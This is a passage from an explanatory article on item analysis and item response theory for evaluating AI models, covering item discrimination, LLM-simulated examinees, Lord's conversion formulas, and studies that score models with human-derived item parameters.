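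The researchers then treated all 168 sets of answers, four from each model, as a class of examinees and calculated an item-rest correlation for every question. They compared these correlations with the questions' discrimination among real learners. Average discrimination is lower for the more advanced questions, so a method could appear accurate just by detecting a question's level. To prevent this, they ranked each question only against others for the same level.

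| Examinees | Correlation with discrimination among learners |
|---|---|
| 42 models in four roles each | 0.231 |
| 42 models with no role | 0.210 |
| One model in four roles (average) | −0.006 |

Nearly all of the agreement came from differences between models, not from the roles. A mixed group of models therefore somewhat resembles a group of learners, which the third step of the objection gives no reason to expect. But the resemblance is faint, since a question's difficulty for real learners, on its own, predicts its discrimination about as well (0.246) as the models do.

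Models did even worse when asked to state a question's discrimination directly. The typical correlation was 0.01, and the best of 168 attempts reached 0.17. Showing three of the models four solved examples taught them roughly what range of values to give, but did not improve their ranking of questions within a level.

More detailed instructions can produce ordered results. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, used 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered. They divided the subject into five skills, such as simplifying a fraction or borrowing from a whole number. A student either has or lacks each skill, so there are 32 possible profiles. In the prompt, they described one profile in plain sentences and asked the model to answer accordingly.

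Without profiles, 536 runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different patterns of right and wrong answers, and in 64 per cent of the runs every answer was right. With profiles there were 133 patterns, compared with 267 among the students. For each of eight model configurations, the average scores of the 32 profiles correlated at 0.92 to 0.98 with the scores predicted from the students' data. But the overall level of the scores was sometimes far off. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, scored about 4 points too low out of 15.

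This is good evidence that a model can answer like students at different stages when the prompt describes those stages, but not that the model has such stages of its own. Telling the model that a student can't borrow from a whole number nearly tells it which problems the student will miss. The Cambridge researchers kept their descriptions short for this reason. Zhou and colleagues also used only one short test, and they measured how well the method recovers difficulty but not discrimination.

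More capable models don't necessarily imitate weak students better. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Benedetto and colleagues, who told models to answer at different ability levels and scored how consistently their accuracy rose with the level. On science questions, GPT-4 scored 0.74 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.86.

### One model, a hundred times

In *The answer may vary*, Buhl (2025) had five models from 2024 each answer 60 multiple-choice questions on anaesthesiology 100 times, without assigning them roles, and compared the results with those of doctors in specialist training. The doctors averaged 57 per cent and the models between 58 and 85 per cent. The share of right answers to each question correlated weakly with the doctors' p for three models (0.28 to 0.29) and not at all for the two best. No model's results predicted the questions' point-biserial correlations among the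 doctors.

The failure on discrimination is unsurprising because repeated runs of one model differ only by luck. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 gave consistent answers from run to run, which left even less variation to correlate. This is the case raised in the objection, a single examinee with no others to compare it with. D fails completely here because the runs don't differ in ability. It would fail in the same way for 100 equally able students, regardless of what or how they had learned.

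### Which uses survive?

The objection rules out inferring a model's stage of learning from an ordinary D. That includes the proposal to tell good learners from bad ones by correlating a model's answers with children's D values, because those values show at most how children who know more differ from children who know less.

The lack of a learning trajectory also weakens an inference that teachers often make. Pupils usually learn to add simple fractions before they subtract mixed ones, so a teacher who sees a pupil subtract mixed fractions can assume the pupil can add simple ones. A machine that passes the hard item may not have learned to do the easy one first, so an evaluator who cares about both should test both.

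Evaluators can still choose items that separate models, because this requires only that the models differ. They can also still look for wrong keys, since it doesn't matter whether the strong models that reject a keyed answer had more training, better data or more computing power. The difficulty index p is still meaningful as a plain count of how many models in a named group passed. Evaluators who want to study learning can use the before-and-after index on checkpoints or on copies of a model with extra training.

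Using models in place of students to try out new questions falls somewhere in between. In the Cambridge study, about 13 per cent of the questions had a discrimination of 0.2 or less among learners. Of the 159 questions (a fifth of the total) that ranked worst on the models' answers, 26 per cent, or about 42, were this weak, compared with about 21 expected in a random selection of the same size. An editor who read only those 159 would still have missed roughly 60 other weak questions. A test maker could therefore use the models to decide which questions to read first, but would need real learners to measure D.

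## Does item response theory solve these problems?

Item response theory is the main attempt to provide what Wright and Stone wanted, item difficulties that don't depend on the reference group. It models the chance that an examinee of a given ability will get an item right. The two-parameter logistic model gives this chance as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−1.7a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the examinee's ability, usually on a scale where the reference group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of a right answer is 50 per cent. Its discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. The 1.7 makes the curve almost match the cumulative normal curve, which earlier versions of the theory used. Some researchers leave it out, so their values of a are 1.7 times as large.

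For an item with a difficulty (b) of 0.87 and a discrimination (a) of 0.75, the chance of a right answer is 8 per cent at an ability (θ) of −1, 25 per cent at 0, 54 per cent at 1 and 81 per cent at 2. These chances form an S-shaped curve when plotted against ability. According to *Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations*, Binet and Simon had already plotted the chance of a right answer against children's age.

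Even very weak examinees guess some multiple-choice answers correctly, so the three-parameter model adds a floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−1.7a(θ − b)))

With c at 0.25, the chance of a correct answer never drops below 25 per cent, and at θ = b it is 62.5 per cent instead of 50. The simpler one-parameter, or Rasch, model leaves out c and gives every item the same a.

At first, nobody knows the examinees' abilities or the item parameters. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe a method of Birnbaum's that estimates both from the response matrix. It starts with a rough estimate of each examinee's ability, such as the number of right answers, and fits a curve to each item. It then uses the curves to improve the ability estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

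### How b and a differ from p and D

A harder item has a higher b but a lower p. The parameter b is a point on the ability scale, whereas p is the share of a particular group that answers the item correctly. D is the difference in that share between two sets of examinees, while a is the steepness of the item's curve.

Suppose that three large groups with normally distributed abilities answer the item above. Its curve is the same for all of them, but p and D are not:

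| Group | Mean ability | Standard deviation | p | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Abler group | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| More uniform group | 0 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The values of D assume that the tester ranks examinees by true ability and compares the top and bottom 27 per cent.

Within a single group, a simple formula links the two kinds of statistic. Suppose that an examinee's performance on the item is a hidden quantity, rθ plus luck, with a standard deviation of 1. The examinee gets the item right whenever this quantity exceeds a cut-off. The correlation r between ability and the hidden quantity is the biserial correlation. If a share p of the group passes, the cut-off is Φ⁻¹(1 − p), the point on the normal curve with a share p of the group above it. Luck has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), so an examinee of ability θ passes with probability

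Φ((rθ − Φ⁻¹(1 − p))/√(1 − r²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is the same as Φ(a(θ − b)) with

a = r/√(1 − r²)

b = Φ⁻¹(1 − p)/r

If p is 0.30 and r is 0.6, the cut-off is 0.524. Then a = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and b = 0.524/0.6 ≈ 0.87, the values for the item above.

The conversion assumes that abilities are normally distributed and that nobody guesses. Testers also have to use the item's correlation with the total score, which contains error, in place of its correlation with ability. Lord, who proposed the formulas, warned that his formula for *a* is crude.

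*Robustness of Lord's Formulas for Item Difficulty and Discrimination Conversions* (Dawber, Rogers and Carbonaro, 2009) tested the formulas on simulated answers from samples of 250 to 1,000 examinees. The formula for a worked well when r was below 0.70, but often gave values that were too high when r was 0.80 or more. The formula for b worked well when p was between 0.15 and 0.85. On two school-leaving exams in Alberta with 118 items in all, every converted a and all but eight of the converted values of b were within 0.2 of the values from specialized software. Classical statistics therefore contain most of the information in a and b when one group has answered every item.

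### Different items and uneven precision

The theory adds more when examinees have answered different items. In an invented example, machine X gets 60 per cent of a set of items with a difficulty (b) of −1 right, and machine Y gets 60 per cent of a set with a difficulty of 1 right. Their accuracy is the same, but if every item has a discrimination (a) of 0.75, X's estimated ability is −0.68 and Y's is 1.32, and X would probably get only about a tenth of Y's items right. The comparison is valid only if both sets of difficulties are on one scale, which requires some shared items or some examinees who answered both sets.

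The theory also shows how precisely a test measures examinees at each level of ability. In the two-parameter model, each item's information is (1.7a)²P(1 − P), and the standard error of θ is 1 divided by the square root of the items' total information. For 40 items like the one above, the standard error is 0.25 at θ = 0.87 but 0.86 at θ = 3.87, where nearly every item is too easy.

Lord's rough formula from the 1950s gives smaller errors near the top of the score range because it measures them in marks. But close to a perfect score, one mark corresponds to a large difference in ability. A test maker can allow for this by choosing items that are informative where precision matters. *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory* (Hambleton and Jones, 1993) gives the example of a scholarship test that has to separate the most able students.

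Item response theory still can't measure ability well on a saturated benchmark. If a machine gets every item right, the best-fitting ability θ is infinite. An evaluator can get a finite value by assuming beforehand which abilities are likely, but that assumption then determines much of the result.

### Do hard items earn more credit?

Item response theory replaces improvised weights, such as 1 − p, with weights that follow from a stated model. In the two-parameter model, hard items earn no extra credit for being hard. When everyone answers the same items, the estimate of θ depends only on the sum of the a values of the items answered correctly. Two examinees with the same sum get the same estimate, even if one passed the easy items and the other passed the hard ones.

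In the three-parameter model, a right answer to a hard item can count for less than a right answer to an easy one, because it is more likely to be a guess. If an examinee has θ = 0 and two four-option items both have a = 1 and c = 0.25, a right answer to the item with b = 1.5 gets about a quarter of the weight of a right answer to the item with b = −1.5. In the earlier five-item example, weights of 1 − p put machine Y, which passed the hard items, far ahead of machine X, but a three-parameter model with equal values of a would put X ahead.

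An item response model that allows for guessing gives less credit for correct answers to hard items when the test-taker misses easy ones. This is sensible for people, who probably guessed, but it will underrate a machine that really can answer hard items and not easy ones.

### Scoring machines with human parameters

An item's a and b are the same for every group once the groups' ability scales have the same zero and unit, but, as Hambleton and Jones stress, only if the model fits. An evaluator who scores machines with human parameters assumes that each item has the same curve for people and machines, which needs to be shown. There is evidence against this for some tests, including the chemistry items on which chatbots and students with equal scores did differently. The simulation for the Spanish exams closely resembled a one-parameter model with human difficulties, and it predicted a stronger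 correlation than the real one.

Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, scored ten AI models on the 2022 and 2023 editions of ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam. They used 358 multiple-choice items and the official three-parameter values, which the education authority estimates from candidates' answers. These are five of the results:

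| AI model | Accuracy | θ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.4% | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 1.73 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.1% | 1.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.1% | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 52.5% | 0.74 |

DeepSeek R1 had slightly more right answers than GPT-4o, but its estimated ability (θ) was almost half a standard deviation lower. Taschetto and Fileto regard θ as much more reliable than accuracy and more comparable with human results, but they left a detailed check of the models' fit to future work. R1 may have missed items that candidates of its level usually pass. If so, the curves fitted to human answers may not describe it.

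A single θ for the whole exam also hides differences between the four subject areas, which the authority scores separately. In mathematics, R1 got 68 per cent right and GPT-4o got 30 per cent. When Taschetto and Fileto fitted a model with four abilities, R1's estimated mathematical ability was 1.69 and GPT-4o's was −0.42. Llama 4 Scout's estimate of 0.80 is hard to believe, because it got only 27 per cent of the mathematics items right, less than the human average of 34 per cent. DeepSeek V3 got 36 per cent right, but its estimate was much lower, at 0.41.

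*PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* (Fang, Oberski and Nguyen, 2025) used 88 eighth-grade mathematics items from TIMSS 2011, an international study that tested about 4,000 pupils in each of 56 countries and regions. Fang and colleagues gave the items to four AI models that can read images, with 11 slightly different prompts each, and calculated the models' abilities from the official TIMSS item parameters.

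GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, came first by both methods. Its lead over the average South Korean pupil was 3.19 standard errors by percentage correct, which is statistically significant, but only 1.25 by θ. Fang and colleagues take the second result to rule out superhuman performance. That goes too far, because a gap that isn't significant could still be real. The comparison was also with a national average, so even a clear lead wouldn't have meant that GPT-4V beat the best pupils.

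The two methods ranked the machines and countries similarly, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the quality of the TIMSS items. They acknowledge that a test validated only on people may not be valid for machines, and call for tests validated on both.

### More than one ability

A model with a single ability θ implies that a machine with a higher θ has a better chance on every item. This is false if one machine is better at law and another at chemistry. Multidimensional models give each examinee several abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each ability.

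*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, applies such a model to the results of 100 AI models on 16 benchmarks with over 34,000 questions. The analysis used no information about what each benchmark was for. It found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning. Scores on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes usually classed as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety. A low BBQ score may therefore mean that a model misunderstood the questions.

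The two dimensions partly reflect the choice of benchmarks, because ten came from a safety collection and the other six measure reasoning. Ai2 says a different mix could produce different dimensions. All the AI models date from March 2025 or earlier.

BenchMIRT predicted whether a model would pass an unseen question with 79 per cent accuracy. A simpler method, which assumed that a model does about as well on each question as on the whole benchmark, was 70 per cent accurate. It ignores differences in difficulty between questions, so adding each question's p might have closed some of the gap. A plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their results on unseen questions.

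Even several abilities may not capture how particular machines do on particular items. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, place machines and items on a map and write

log odds of a right answer = θ + β − distance

Luo and colleagues fitted a latent-space model to the answers of 1,348 AI models to 5,761 items from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. The latent-space model places machines and items on a map. A machine's chance of answering an item correctly depends on the machine's parameter θ, the item's easiness β, and the distance between the machine and the item on the map. Two machines with equal θ can therefore have different chances on the same item.

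Items with the same correct answer often lay close together. On one set of 250 logic puzzles, a model called BgGPT passed all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, did the opposite. Their totals were about what guessing would give, but their answers were completely predictable, like those of the models that kept answering "wolf" on the older bAbI benchmark.

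Patterns like this violate an assumption of most item response models, that once θ is known, success on one item gives no information about success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that the problem doesn't depend on memory between questions, because a machine that starts every question afresh can still have the same bias each time.

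Luo and colleagues then estimated how much doing better on items with particular correct answers contributed to each model's score. A version of Phi-3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 had total scores only 14 items apart, but their results differed on 2,158 items. Removing the estimated contribution moved the Phi model from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. The median change among all the models was 61 places.

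The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better. In a separate test with 17 models, Luo and colleagues ranked the models by their choice of letters. Adjusting for preferences between letters lowered that ranking's correlation with a ranking based on the text of the options from 0.98 to 0.88. Someone still has to decide whether a habit of favouring one answer should count against a machine.

### The reference group still matters

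When evaluators estimate a and b from machines instead of people, they no longer have to assume that the two groups share the same curves. But θ = 0 is then usually the average ability of the machines tested, so adding 50 weak ones would move it. Evaluators can correct for this shift with shared items, provided the items' curves haven't changed. If newer models saw some of the items in training, those items will look easier for them than their ability would predict.

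Discrimination seems to be particularly unstable. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 AI models the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and fitted separate item response models for each language. In the two-parameter model, the average correlation between two languages was 0.48 for difficulty (b) but only about 0.10 for discrimination (a). Within a language, estimates from separate halves of the AI models agreed well, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason for the low correlation. Evaluators therefore shouldn't reuse English values of a for a translated test, but because translation can change an item, the study doesn't show that parameters differ between groups of machines.

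Dependence between AI models remains a problem too. Standard methods treat each row of the response matrix as a separate examinee, so ten near-copies of a model count as ten examinees. Land and Bikel chose 114 models for their search for wrong keys, avoiding pairs whose right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. This removed the closest copies, but the highest remaining correlation was 0.78. The rule may also exclude a model that correlates with another only because both are very good.

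The number of independent machines limits precision in any case. In simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), the error in item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of examinees, so halving the error took four times as many examinees. Recording the probability that a machine gives to the right answer, instead of a 1 or 0, reduced the error without adding machines, but evaluators may not have access to these probabilities.

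### When are p and D enough?

Hambleton and Jones suggest 200 to 500 examinees for classical item statistics and generally more than 500 for item response models. Few evaluators have even 200 AI models, let alone 200 independent ones. With samples this small, complex item response models can give absurd results, as Ramprasath found.

If every machine has answered the same items, testers can usually find items that are too easy or may have a wrong key by looking at p, the item-rest correlation and how many machines chose each option. Hambleton and Jones consider this kind of analysis invaluable even for testers who later use item response theory. The BenchMIRT comparison suggests that plain accuracy is also a reasonable way to rank the machines.

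Item response theory is worth the extra work when machines have answered different items, or when an evaluator wants to choose each machine's next item based on its answers so far. In both cases, the evaluator should first check that the fitted curves predict answers that were not used to estimate them.
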